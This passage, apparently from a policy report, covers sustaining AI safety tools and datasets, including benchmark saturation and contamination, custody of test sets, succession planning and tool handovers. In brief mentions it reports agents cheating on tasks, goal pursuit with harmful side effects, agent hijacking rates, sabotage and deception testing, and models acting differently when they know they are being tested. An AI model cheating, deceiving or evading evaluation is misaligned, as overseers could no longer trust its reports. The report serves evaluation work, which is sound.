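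If money ran short, Decode could close Neuronpedia in stages, starting with live experiments and leaving the existing pages online. Neuronpedia already stores the results of many searches and steering experiments, in which users edit a model's activations to change its behaviour, so it can show them without using a GPU. Links in papers would keep working, and Decode would pay only for storage, a database and a small web server. A donor could cover those costs several years in advance, which would give another organisation time to decide whether to restart live experiments.

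NDIF has no similarly cheap version, because its users need new computations on models too large to run elsewhere. Its server software is public, so another supercomputing centre could run it, but that centre would need comparable GPUs and people who know the system. The end date of the present grant is at least known. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 and plans to use NDIF will probably still be working on a thesis in April 2028, so an announcement that spring about what comes next would be too late for the student to plan around.

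## Why red-teaming datasets and benchmarks wear out

A red-teaming dataset has no GPU bill, and if enough people keep copies, it can last longer than the organisation that made it. But it can still lose most of its value within two or three years, because its usefulness depends on the models researchers test with it. Those models may reach the top score, may have been trained on the questions, or may pose new risks that the questions don't cover.

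### Saturation

A benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, is saturated once chance could explain the gaps between the best scores. HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests, is near that point. When the cloud company Ubicloud tested four models, three refused 96 to 99 per cent of HarmBench's prompts.

The number of prompts determines whether such scores still separate models. With 400 prompts, the gap between 96 and 99 per cent is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between 98 and 99 per cent is only 1.2 times its standard error, and a researcher would need about 2,300 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

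Small differences between near-perfect scores matter more in safety than in most subjects, because a model that helps with even 1 per cent of requests for a weapon is dangerous. A model with a perfect score on 400 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 harmful answers per million similar requests.

To detect saturation, researchers check whether the top scores differ by less than the margin of error and whether the best score has stopped rising. The best score may stop well below 100 per cent if some questions are faulty.

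### Contamination

Contamination means that a model saw a test's questions or answers during training. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model passes a task if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and developers regularly quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI stopped quoting scores in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

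OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. Another model judged how much each revealed. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

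This method shows that a model has memorised something, but not how much this has raised its score. To estimate the effect, a benchmark's makers can write new questions in the same way, keep them private and compare the model's scores on the two sets. The new questions might be harder, so the makers should also test an older model that predates the public set. If the older model scores equally well on both sets and the newer one scores much better on the public set, contamination is the likely reason.

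Makers can also put a canary string, a unique random code, in every file so that developers can remove any page containing it from their training data. OpenAI recommends strictly following such markers and password-protecting published test files.

Developers have good reason to train a model to refuse the harmful requests in a public red-teaming dataset, so training on the test isn't necessarily cheating. But the model's score on that dataset is then little evidence of whether it would refuse new requests. Ubicloud gives this as a reason for caution about HarmBench, which developers have heavily optimised their models against.

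### When a test no longer covers the main risk

A dataset can also lose relevance when it still measures a behaviour accurately but that behaviour is no longer the main concern. HarmBench and AILuminate, for example, send a model one message and grade one reply. Cisco (2026) argues that such tests understate risks that build up over a conversation. The limitation is real, although Cisco sells security products for AI and so gains if customers distrust free tests.

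AI agents make the problem worse, because they can do damage that nobody requested. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, warns that in recent incidents models pursued their goals persistently, often with harmful side effects. But the index measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it would miss many such incidents. The company calls this version a starting point.

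To detect this kind of decay, someone has to compare the test with real incidents and with how people now use models, because scores alone don't show it. One warning sign is a safety score that rises in step with general ability, because the test may be measuring that ability instead of safety.

Some newer tests measure agents' conduct directly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour, records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate ranged from 0.8 to 18.6 per cent among four models in its November 2026 reports, so the test still separates them clearly.

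### Four red-teaming datasets

The makers of these four datasets seem to have paid for them largely from their own budgets, which means company money for Anthropic's dataset and mostly charitable donations for the Center for AI Safety's share of HarmBench. The British government paid for part of AgentHarm.

| | Anthropic's red-team data | HarmBench | AgentHarm | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
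| Released | August 2022 | February 2024 | October 2024 | December 2024 |
| Makers | Anthropic | Center for AI Safety and university researchers | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute and others | MLCommons |
| Size | 38,961 conversations | 510 requests | 110 tasks, or 440 with variations | 24,000 prompts |
| Licence | MIT | MIT | MIT, with an added limit to safety work | Creative Commons, for the public part |
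| Host | GitHub and Hugging Face | GitHub | Hugging Face | GitHub, for the public part |

Anthropic paid people to try to get its models to say harmful things, then published the conversations. Two years later, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) still used this data, along with HarmBench and three other tests, to compare 24 models. The conversations are now mainly of historical interest because the attackers were responding to a 2022 model. A current model would have replied differently, so the attackers' later messages may make no sense as responses to it.

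HarmBench reached version 1.0 in the month of its first release and became a common source of prompts for other studies. Researchers can no longer use it to rank the best models reliably, but they can still use it to detect serious faults. If a new model refuses only 70 per cent of these well-known requests, something has gone wrong in its training.

AgentHarm tests whether a model with tools will carry out a harmful task over several steps. This keeps it closer to current risks than HarmBench, although its simulated tools will become outdated as real agents get new ones. Abbas and colleagues listed it in 2025 among the tests in Inspect Evals, so people other than its creators have maintained its code.

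AILuminate is the only one of the four with a large secret test set and a public grade. MLCommons, whose member organisations can share the work, added French prompts to it in 2025.

None of the four is among the five tests in Artificial Analysis' December 2026 index. A dataset can also fall out of use without saturating or leaking. A review cited by Kaiyom and colleagues found that only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. A funder who pays to preserve every safety dataset would therefore spend much of the money on ones that hardly anyone has used.

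### Replacing a worn-out benchmark

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious faults. In many cases, correct repairs failed because the hidden tests required details that the task didn't mention.

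About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, were faulty. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84 per cent, so the leading models had only about three points left to gain. A much higher score would have suggested that a model had seen the answers.

The SWE-bench Verified dataset is still available and people still run it, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels it "flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

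OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and an audit found that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so models could score above 70 per cent, which would have been the limit if all the broken tasks had been impossible. The score therefore included failures caused by faulty tasks as well as passes for incomplete repairs.

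Finding such faults takes a lot of work. Automatic checks flagged 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. AI agents also investigated the tasks and usually found the same kinds of fault as the engineers, so later audits may take less human work.

A cheaper way to renew a benchmark is to drop the questions that models now answer correctly. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics test, because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. The company also cut its own factual test, AA-Omniscience, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy. It also corrected some of the remaining questions and added new ones.

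Dropping easy questions without checking the rest can make a test worse, because models also fail faulty questions, so those stay in. In SWE-bench Verified, known faulty tasks made up 16 per cent of the whole set but 59 per cent of the hard tasks that OpenAI examined, so a new version with only those hard tasks would have been mostly faulty.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has been renewed more carefully. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built HLE because models were scoring above 90 per cent on older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI reports that it had 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. In early 2025 the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

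Some of HLE's questions were also wrong or unclear. Outside reviewers confirmed that 641 questions were correct as written and repaired another 1,170. HLE's makers then released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

Better questions make the scores easier to trust, but they don't leave models much more room to improve. Artificial Analysis had already measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. The new set is also public, and most of it comes from questions that developers could have seen since early 2025. Scale AI describes separate, private HLE questions that can be used to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The private questions still matter after the renewal, because correcting a public question doesn't remove the original from a model's training data.

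### The choice between public and private test data

Whoever holds a test's questions has to decide whether to publish them. Anyone can copy a public dataset, so it will probably outlast its maker, but developers may train their models on it. Keeping the dataset private keeps it useful for longer, but it can vanish if the organization holding it closes.

*HLE*'s makers ask users on the dataset card not to share or re-upload the questions, although the MIT licence allows both. Users who comply help prevent leaks, but they also leave fewer independent copies in case the official one disappears.

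Secrecy also prevents outsiders from auditing a test by inspecting its tasks, so users have to trust its maker's checks. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, which another company had made, because 731 of its tasks were public. Nor does secrecy stop models from improving until they saturate a test.

A custodian also can't keep questions entirely secret when testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because it has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the custodian can't easily check whether it has complied. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the custodian can run them on its own computers, as Artificial Analysis does for its safety index.

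Harmful content also limits who can take over a dataset. A university library might store Neuronpedia's records but refuse a collection of successful attempts to get help with biological weapons. Laws on child sexual abuse material also restrict who may hold some content. A government institute or a specialist testing company could be better suited to hold such data, but there are far fewer of those than libraries.

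The prompts are usually less dangerous than the answers, so a custodian can reduce the risk by storing the two separately. An archive might then accept the prompts and scoring rules, while a specialist keeps the answers. Anthropic's 2022 release included both sides of each conversation, but its models had much less knowledge than current ones, so publishing the equivalent for a 2026 model would be riskier.

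### What each arrangement costs and what survives

Under gated access, people apply to use a dataset and agree to conditions before they receive it. If checking an application takes two hours and 200 people apply each year, the checks take up about a quarter of one person's working time. Leaks are a harder problem, because every approved user can leak the data. If each user has a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the annual chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five users and 39 per cent with fifty. Gating therefore works better for a few trusted testers than for a whole research field.

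The custodian of a held-back test set never gives out the questions and runs the test for everyone. This greatly reduces leaks but creates work whenever a developer releases a model. Gray Swan keeps the questions in its 17 benchmarks private and has published reports on 78 models. A company whose business is testing can pay for this work, but a university group would struggle to keep up after its grant ended.

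Regular replacement means retiring old questions and writing new ones on a schedule. HLE's prizes averaged $200 per question for 2,500 questions. At that price, replacing all 510 requests in HarmBench would cost about $102,000, plus staff time and checking. Harmful requests may take less expertise to write than graduate-level physics questions, but someone also has to write clear rules for grading the answers.

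Competitions are another source of new material. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 public challenges, an average of roughly $53,000 or more per challenge. New attacks can apparently still reveal differences in resistance between models when old ones no longer do. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the weakest.

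| Arrangement | Main cost | Main weakness | What survives if the maker closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Almost none | Developers can train on it | Whatever others have copied |
| Gated access | Checking applications | Any approved user can leak it | Users' copies, if the conditions let them share | 
| Held-back test set | Testing every new model | Outsiders can't check the questions | Published scores, unless someone else holds the questions |
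| Regular replacement | Writing and checking new questions | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare | Retired questions, if published, and the method |

A small organisation could combine the last two. It might keep a set of 510 prompts private, replace a quarter of them each year and publish the ones it retires. At HLE's price, the new prompts would cost about $26,000 a year. Researchers could compare scores from one year to the next on the prompts that stayed the same. If the organisation closed, the retired prompts would remain public, and others could use them as examples for writing more.

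The current prompts would still be lost unless another organisation had a copy and permission to use it. Artificial Analysis keeps internal copies of every dataset it runs, but it has no evident duty to maintain them for others. Abbas and colleagues found in 2025 that private test sets had no standard system of access, which made it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on them. They proposed a central, trusted system for holding and using these sets. This could keep a test available if its maker closed, but a single leak could spoil many tests. Makers would therefore be safer using two or three custodians than one.

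## What happens when an organisation closes or hands over a tool

A private test set can disappear the day its owner closes. Most tools take a year or more to fail, and the early stages are easy to miss because the website still loads and the software still installs.

### The order in which things stop

Suppose a nonprofit has a website, a Python package and a private dataset, and its money runs out in January. Some staff will have left before then, because people who know a grant is ending look for other work. Part-timers can leave soonest. Arcadia Impact's 2025 appeal on Manifund listed six people on the Inspect Evals team, only one of whom was due to work 40 hours a week. Another had a job at a bank, and a third was also contracting with Anthropic.

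When the salaries stop, reviews and repairs stop too, apart from what former staff do as a favour. Paid accounts lapse next. If the website sends questions to a commercial model, that feature fails once the credit runs out. Cloud companies typically suspend a customer's servers after one or two unpaid bills and delete the stored data some weeks later, so by summer the nonprofit may have lost the only copy of its private dataset.

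The domain name lasts until its next renewal date. For most common kinds of domain, the owner then has up to about two and a half months to recover the name before anyone can buy it. The buyer can receive email sent to the old addresses, including password resets. In May 2022 somebody bought the expired domain used in the email address of the maintainer of ctx, a small Python package. The buyer reset the maintainer's password, took over the package and published versions designed to steal users' keys.

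The package may outlast everything else, because the public registry that distributes it is free. It works until a dependency changes, which may happen soon because a new version of Python comes out every October. Users who still need the tool then write private fixes, and several organisations may fix the same fault separately.

### What an open licence leaves out

Anyone can fork open-source code after the organisation that owns it closes. But the licence covers only what the organisation published, and a successor needs several other things.

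| What a successor needs | Who controls it | If nobody hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| The right to publish new versions under the package's name | Account holders at the registry | Users keep getting the last release |
| The domain name | Whoever registered it | Links break, and a stranger may buy the name |
| Private data, such as held-back prompts | The organisation, within the limits of its contracts | The data disappears, or nobody may legally use it |
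| The trademark | The organisation | A fork may need a new name |
| Knowledge of how the tool works | The maintainers | The successor has to work it out again |

Publishing rights matter most for a library. Python users normally install packages by name from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and they get whatever the account holders last published. Even a better fork won't reach them until they learn its new name. PyPI can reassign an abandoned name, but only if the project has had no release for a year and the owner has not answered three messages over six weeks. The applicant must also show an improved fork and explain why a different name won't do. Users could therefore wait more than a year for a fix under the original name.

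Links can break even when an organisation is healthy. Longterm Wiki records that the address of a grant page from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, leads to the organisation's home page, and that the original text is no longer there.

The loss of knowledge is harder to see, but *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) measured part of it by trying to reconstruct past results from one saved version of Inspect Evals. Only 14 of 124 tests had enough evidence to do this. Many of the others still had their code, but lacked either evidence that could be connected to a particular result or the outputs of the models in the original comparison. Running the test again doesn't solve this, because the model, the judge or the test environment may have changed since.

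AgentDojo measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. By the published scoring method, attacks succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2 per cent against GPT-4o-mini. Another documented method, which takes account of how useful the agent was, gives 32.0 and 19.7 per cent for the same attacks. Claude 3.5 ranked safest under both methods. A successor who didn't know which method the earlier team had used could reverse the ranking of Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini without making any error in the code.

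Qin and Tong apply a strict standard, and their count covers only one collection, Inspect Evals. But its records were already incomplete while it was still operating, so if it had closed, its successor would have started with incomplete records.

### Charity law and fiscal sponsors

The organisation usually owns a tool's domain, trademark and private data, even if one maintainer created them all. An insolvent company's assets go towards paying its creditors, so the highest bidder may get a tool's name and secret prompts.

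Charities have tighter rules about what happens to their assets when they close. A US charity with tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) must dedicate its assets permanently to charitable purposes. When it closes, it first pays its debts, then passes what remains to another charity or to a government for public use. The rules in England and Wales have much the same effect, and a charity's governing document normally directs the remainder to similar purposes. A funder may also be entitled to reclaim any grant money the charity hasn't spent.

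These rules restrict who may receive a tool, but they don't require anyone to run it. A board can comply by giving the domain and data to a charity that stores them without running the tool. Under these rules, a charity can also sell a tool to an AI company at a fair price if the money goes to charitable purposes. Contracts may block a transfer that charity law allows. For instance, an AI company may have shared confidential material with one auditor on terms that don't cover a successor.

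A fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and signs contracts for a project, can make the transfer simpler. In the fullest form of sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which owns the assets and employs the staff. *How we're funded* describes a similar arrangement for PREreview, a service for reviewing research papers before journals publish them. PREreview is a project of the charity Code for Science & Society, which helps it hire and manage staff. If all the leaders of such a project left, the sponsor would still exist and could pass the assets to another charity.

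In a lighter form of sponsorship, the project is a separate body and the sponsor only passes donations on to it. The founders then keep the accounts, and the sponsor may have no right to them. For example, users can't tell whether Neuronpedia or Ashgro owns the site's domain just from knowing that Ashgro is the sponsor.

Sponsors can also close. In February 2024 Open Collective Foundation, which sponsored more than 600 American projects, announced that it would shut down. Projects had until the end of September to spend their money or move it elsewhere. Many had money in the bank but still had to find a new legal home.

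### Replacing a tool: Vivaria and Apollo's framework

Closing a tool is least disruptive when its owner has found something better. METR ran its evaluations on Vivaria, a web application it built, before it began moving to Inspect. METR's *Vivaria*, the tool's documentation, recommends Inspect for new projects. METR is winding down work on new features, but existing users can keep using Vivaria, and the code remains open source.

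Users who move to another tool still lose some features. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), written before the switch, lists what each tool lacked. Vivaria could take an agent back to an earlier point in its run, change its settings and restart it from there. It could also hold each action until a person approved it. Inspect had neither feature at the time, though its developers were about to add human approval. But Inspect could export logs for anyone to read, while Vivaria's users needed access to the same server. Inspect could also run simple question-and-answer tests, which Vivaria was not designed for.

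METR avoided having to maintain a whole framework alone, but running evaluations still took work. It built another platform, Hawk, around Inspect. According to METR's *Running Scout Scans*, Hawk provides the servers, a managed connection to AI models and a store for results. METR has also advertised for an infrastructure engineer to look after its deployment of Inspect and its own wrapper.

Apollo Research similarly switched to Inspect after running tens of thousands of test items on its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives arguments for and against the switch. Sharing a framework would avoid duplicated work and make it easier to exchange tests, which Apollo had found "quite painful" in earlier collaborations. But Apollo would lose control over design decisions and might wait longer for features it needed. It also expected to spend weeks rewriting existing tests and finding new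 bugs.

Apollo chose Inspect partly because of the quality of its team. During the three-month trial, Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours, and they added many requested features by the next morning. Apollo also expected Inspect to later add some features that would have taken Apollo months to build, including secure spaces for agents to work in. Apollo was therefore relying on future work by people it didn't employ, and it believed they would maintain the software for "at least a few years".

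JJ Allaire, who led that team at the UK AI Security Institute, has a long record in open-source software. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) lists RStudio and Quarto, two widely used tools for data analysis and publishing, among his earlier projects. Allaire is now at Meridian Labs, a separate nonprofit, so assessing whether Apollo's confidence in the government team still holds partly means looking at Meridian too.

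Both replacements went smoothly because the owners were solvent, chose the timing and had staff to move their own tests. An organisation that has run out of money has none of these advantages. Its users would have to judge the alternatives and pay for the move themselves.

### A planned transfer: Petri

Petri tests AI models for problems such as deception and willingness to help with harmful requests. One model, the auditor, acts out a situation with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

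Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that Anthropic had transferred Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic said it wanted the tool to be independent of any AI lab so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. The concern is reasonable, because a company can easily dismiss a bad score on a competitor's test, and few people are persuaded when a company does well on its own.

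Meridian Labs was well placed to take over Petri because it already helped to develop Inspect, which Petri runs on, and so knew much of the software. Anthropic was still in business and still using Petri, so it had the staff and a reason to answer questions. The handover came with a major new version, which lets users change the auditor and the target separately. Models may behave differently if they can tell that they are in a test, so an add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running a model with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product.

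Meridian Labs' release notes for version 3 show steady maintenance. The maintainers kept the version 2 code on a separate branch so that users could still find it. They also fixed a fault that had led some models from Google and xAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, to reject Petri's description of a tool. Users still had to do the ordinary work of adapting to new versions after the handover. Another release changed how they connect their own agents to Petri, so anyone who had written such a connection for an earlier version 3 release had to revise it.

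### Independence and concentration at Meridian Labs

The transfer makes Petri independent in one respect, because Anthropic can no longer decide alone what the official version tests. Its independence also depends on who funds Meridian Labs, who sits on the nonprofit's board and how long its reserves would last, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Mitchell's report mentions any of these. If one AI company supplied most of the nonprofit's income, that company could still have considerable influence over Petri. Users must also choose models to act as auditor and judge, and those who use Claude for both still rely on Anthropic's product.

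Critics may also object to charitable funding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters fund much AI safety work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. A list of funders would not satisfy every critic, but it would let users judge the ties for themselves.

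Meridian Labs also has a growing number of tools to look after. Besides Inspect and Petri, it maintains Scout, which searches the transcripts of AI agents for problems such as broken test environments. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can handle thousands of transcripts at a time. The UK AI Security Institute built Scout with Meridian Labs, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, helped shape its features. METR runs Scout on Hawk. Anthony Duong, an outside contributor, reports on Manifund that the nonprofit based its package for running tests in the Harbor format, and part of its sandbox collection, on his code.

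An example with invented numbers shows the effect of this concentration. Suppose each small organisation has a 10 per cent chance of closing in a given year. If five organisations each maintain one tool and close independently of one another, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one tool loses its maintainer, but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five do. If a single organisation maintains all five, both chances are 10 per cent. The average loss is half a tool a year in both cases, but with five organisations, users who lose one tool would nearly always have a working alternative.

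In practice the gap is smaller, because five safety nonprofits would probably share a main funder and could fail together. One larger team may also be less likely to close, and its members can cover for each other. These are good reasons to put related tools together, but doing so leaves fewer fallbacks. METR and Apollo used to have their own frameworks, and both have moved to Inspect.

If Meridian Labs closed, some tools would fare worse than others. Inspect's code is in the UK government's account, and the institute's engineers already work on it, so they could keep maintaining it. Petri has no comparable second maintainer. Anthropic knows the tool best and could fork it, but that would bring back the problem the transfer was meant to solve.

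Publishing rights are a more immediate concern. PyPI lists 15 packages on Allaire's personal account, 13 of them for Inspect, Petri and related tools. The account page doesn't show who else can publish them. depscope's *inspect-scout*, an automatically generated summary, lists one maintainer for Scout and about 138,000 downloads a week. Such summaries can be wrong, and Meridian Labs may have other arrangements. If not, giving a second trusted person the same rights could remove much of the risk in an afternoon.

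Anthropic compares the transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs with its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. The aims are similar, but the Linux Foundation has hundreds of dues-paying corporate members and has looked after shared software for decades, while Meridian Labs has more specialised knowledge and a much shorter history. The transfer was probably still right for Petri, because more money could not have made Anthropic a neutral owner. However, money and planning can provide a second steward.

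### Closure by a sponsor or a host

A tool can close even when its owner is wealthy. Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and kept tables of the best results on thousands of tests. Facebook, now Meta, took over the project in 2019. In July 2025 Meta shut the site with little public warning and redirected its address to a page on GitHub. Meta could have afforded the hosting, since it expected to spend more than $66 billion on capital investment that year.

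Much of the content survived because the project had regularly published its data under a Creative Commons licence. An archive on Hugging Face holds the last files, including the links between papers and code and the tables of results. Hugging Face also worked with Meta on a successor, a page of trending papers with links to their code, but it did not continue the old site's full set of tables. Researchers could still look up who had the top result on a test in early 2025, but they no longer had a shared place to add new results, and links to the old pages no longer worked as they had.

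The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, closed because of decisions made by its host university. Nick Bostrom founded it at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it did some of the earliest academic research on risks from advanced AI. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. A larger grant could not have kept it open, because the university controlled whether it could accept one.

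The institute's web address was part of the university's domain, so its staff could not take it with them. Other people's papers had linked to reports there for almost two decades, and only the university could keep those links working. After the closure, a separate site carried a closing statement and a final report by Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that copies public web pages, has many of the old pages. Published papers were also safe in journals and on authors' own sites, but material that existed only on the institute's pages was more likely to be lost.

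The institute's AI governance group became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021, and had its own staff, funders and website by the time the institute closed. People who maintain a tool at a university could also form an independent nonprofit while they are on good terms with the university, or at least register the tool's domain outside it.

### The security risk of a hurried handover

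When a maintainer stops answering, users want someone to take over quickly, and an attacker can exploit this. For years one volunteer did most of the work on XZ Utils, a file-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes, and in 2022 several other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Investigators suspect that the same people ran all these accounts.

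Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 published two releases with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new releases.

The attacker waited patiently while complaints created the pressure to hurry. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a neglected safety tool to get new maintainers, because genuine users make similar complaints. Evaluation frameworks are also attractive targets because they often have access to keys for paid AI models, and a small change to their scoring code could make a dangerous model look safe without producing an error.

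Checking a newcomer's record helps, but Jia Tan had contributed to XZ for more than two years before the backdoor appeared. Limiting what any one person can do is safer. A project can require two people to approve every release and give a new maintainer the right to review changes well before the right to publish them. It can also have an automatic system build each release from the public code. Part of the XZ backdoor was only in the release files, so someone reading the public code would not have seen it.

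These precautions take time, so a team can complete them only if it starts before the money runs out. The TransformerLens team had some time for them in its second handover, which was to a contributor it already knew.

### What a usable succession plan contains

A succession plan should work even if the person who wrote it is unreachable. It starts with a list of every account the tool needs, from the package registry to the domain registrar. At least two people, preferably with different employers, should control each account. The plan also names a successor that has agreed in writing, since an organisation can't be expected to take on a tool's bills and user complaints just because the plan names it.

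Private data needs a separate agreement, under which one or two custodians hold encrypted copies. The agreement states when they may use the copies, for example after the owner's board votes to close or after 90 days without a reply. Someone has to check beforehand that contracts with AI companies and data suppliers allow this arrangement. For a public grade such as AILuminate's, the custodians would also need the exact judging models and scoring rules.

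An organisation should keep the money for closing a tool separate from its normal budget. A maintainer paid $10,000 a month who stays for three months after the closure to help the successor would cost $30,000. Storing as much data as Neuronpedia's for five years would add about $6,900, and renewing a domain for ten years perhaps $200, for a total of about $37,000. The reserve shouldn't come from a donor whose failure might force the organisation to return it, as happened to some recipients of FTX money.

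A plan also needs dates, because directors who still hope for a grant tend to postpone bad news. One workable timetable ties each step to how much money is left:

| Months of money left | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 | Tell the main funder and the named successor |
| 6 | Tell users, and stop adding features |
| 3 | Have the successor publish a release while the maintainers watch |
| 1 | Publish a last release, freeze the website and renew the domain for ten years |
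| 0 | Use the reserve to pay one maintainer to answer questions |

The early warning may frighten off donors or staff. Telling the funder and the successor privately first reduces that risk, and six months' notice still gives users more time than Humanloop's customers had.

The same approach helps when a leader leaves and the organisation carries on. When Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, the institute already had full funding for its planned 2026 programmes. GeekWire reports that Farhadi had wanted to secure that funding before he left. A maintainer of a small library can't raise a year's budget so easily, but can try not to leave the month a grant ends.

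Teams should test the handover plan once a year by asking someone outside the core team to publish a trial release using only the written instructions. If that person has to ask where a password is or why a test fails, the maintainers can add the answer to the instructions while they still remember it.

Some succession plans should end with nobody taking over the tool. For a tool like Vivaria, whose main user has found a replacement, it may be enough to publish a final release, save a copy and direct people to the replacement. Paying a new maintainer would take money from a tool that people still need.

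## Public funding: lessons from scientific databases and services

Governments pay for much of the infrastructure that scientists share, including telescopes, supercomputers and gene databases. A research agency can award a grant for a few years and then decide whether to renew it, as the US National Science Foundation may do for the National Deep Inference Fabric in 2028. A government can also set up a permanent body with its own staff, or several countries can sign an agreement to share the cost. Some scientific databases have lasted for decades on this kind of funding, but most have not.

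| | Protein Data Bank | ELIXIR | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Stores the structures of proteins and other large molecules | Coordinates biological databases across Europe | Tests AI models and helps develop Inspect |
| Started | 1971 | 2013 | 2023 |
| Source of money | Grants from several agencies and countries | Fees from member states | British government |
| Budget | About $7 million a year for the US centre from 2019 | Several million euros a year for joint work | £66 million a year |
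| Who governs it | The partner centres, jointly | A board of member states | Ministers |

### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank records where the atoms are in proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and has more than 260,000 today, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. Scientific journals generally won't publish a new structure until the researchers have deposited it there, so the archive gets its contents for free and people in the field have to use it.

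The archive has already continued through a change of steward. *John L. Markley, a legacy of service in structural biology* reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory ran it until 1998, when the RCSB, a consortium of groups at Rutgers University, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the standards agency NIST, took over. NSF had opened the grant to competition, and Brookhaven lost. The two teams then spent months on the handover. Users are better protected when a funder can choose a new steward and pay both teams during the handover, but few safety tools have such a funder.

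NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy jointly fund the US centre. In 2019 they awarded it $34.5 million for five years, or $6.9 million a year. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $23 billion, or about $100,000 per structure. Nobody would need to repeat every experiment, but even if only a tenth of the structures were worth replacing, the US centre's annual funding would be 0.3 per cent of the cost of replacing them.

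Old contents are a weaker reason to fund a safety tool than to fund a scientific database. A protein structure from 1975 is still useful if the measurements were good, but a funder who maintains a safety tool is mostly paying for its usefulness over the next year or two.

In 2003 the American centre and its counterparts in Europe and Japan founded a joint organisation, the Worldwide Protein Data Bank. Each centre checks new structures from its own part of the world, and all of them distribute the same archive. This costs much less than running three separate databases, because the centres share the slow job of checking and duplicate only the storage, which is cheap. If the US grant lapsed, the other centres would still have the full archive and people who know how to run it, though they would have to take on the American deposits as well. Anyone else can copy the archive too. *RCSB Protein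 Data Bank* states that all of it is under CC0, a licence that waives the owner's rights.

### Permanent bodies and agreements between states

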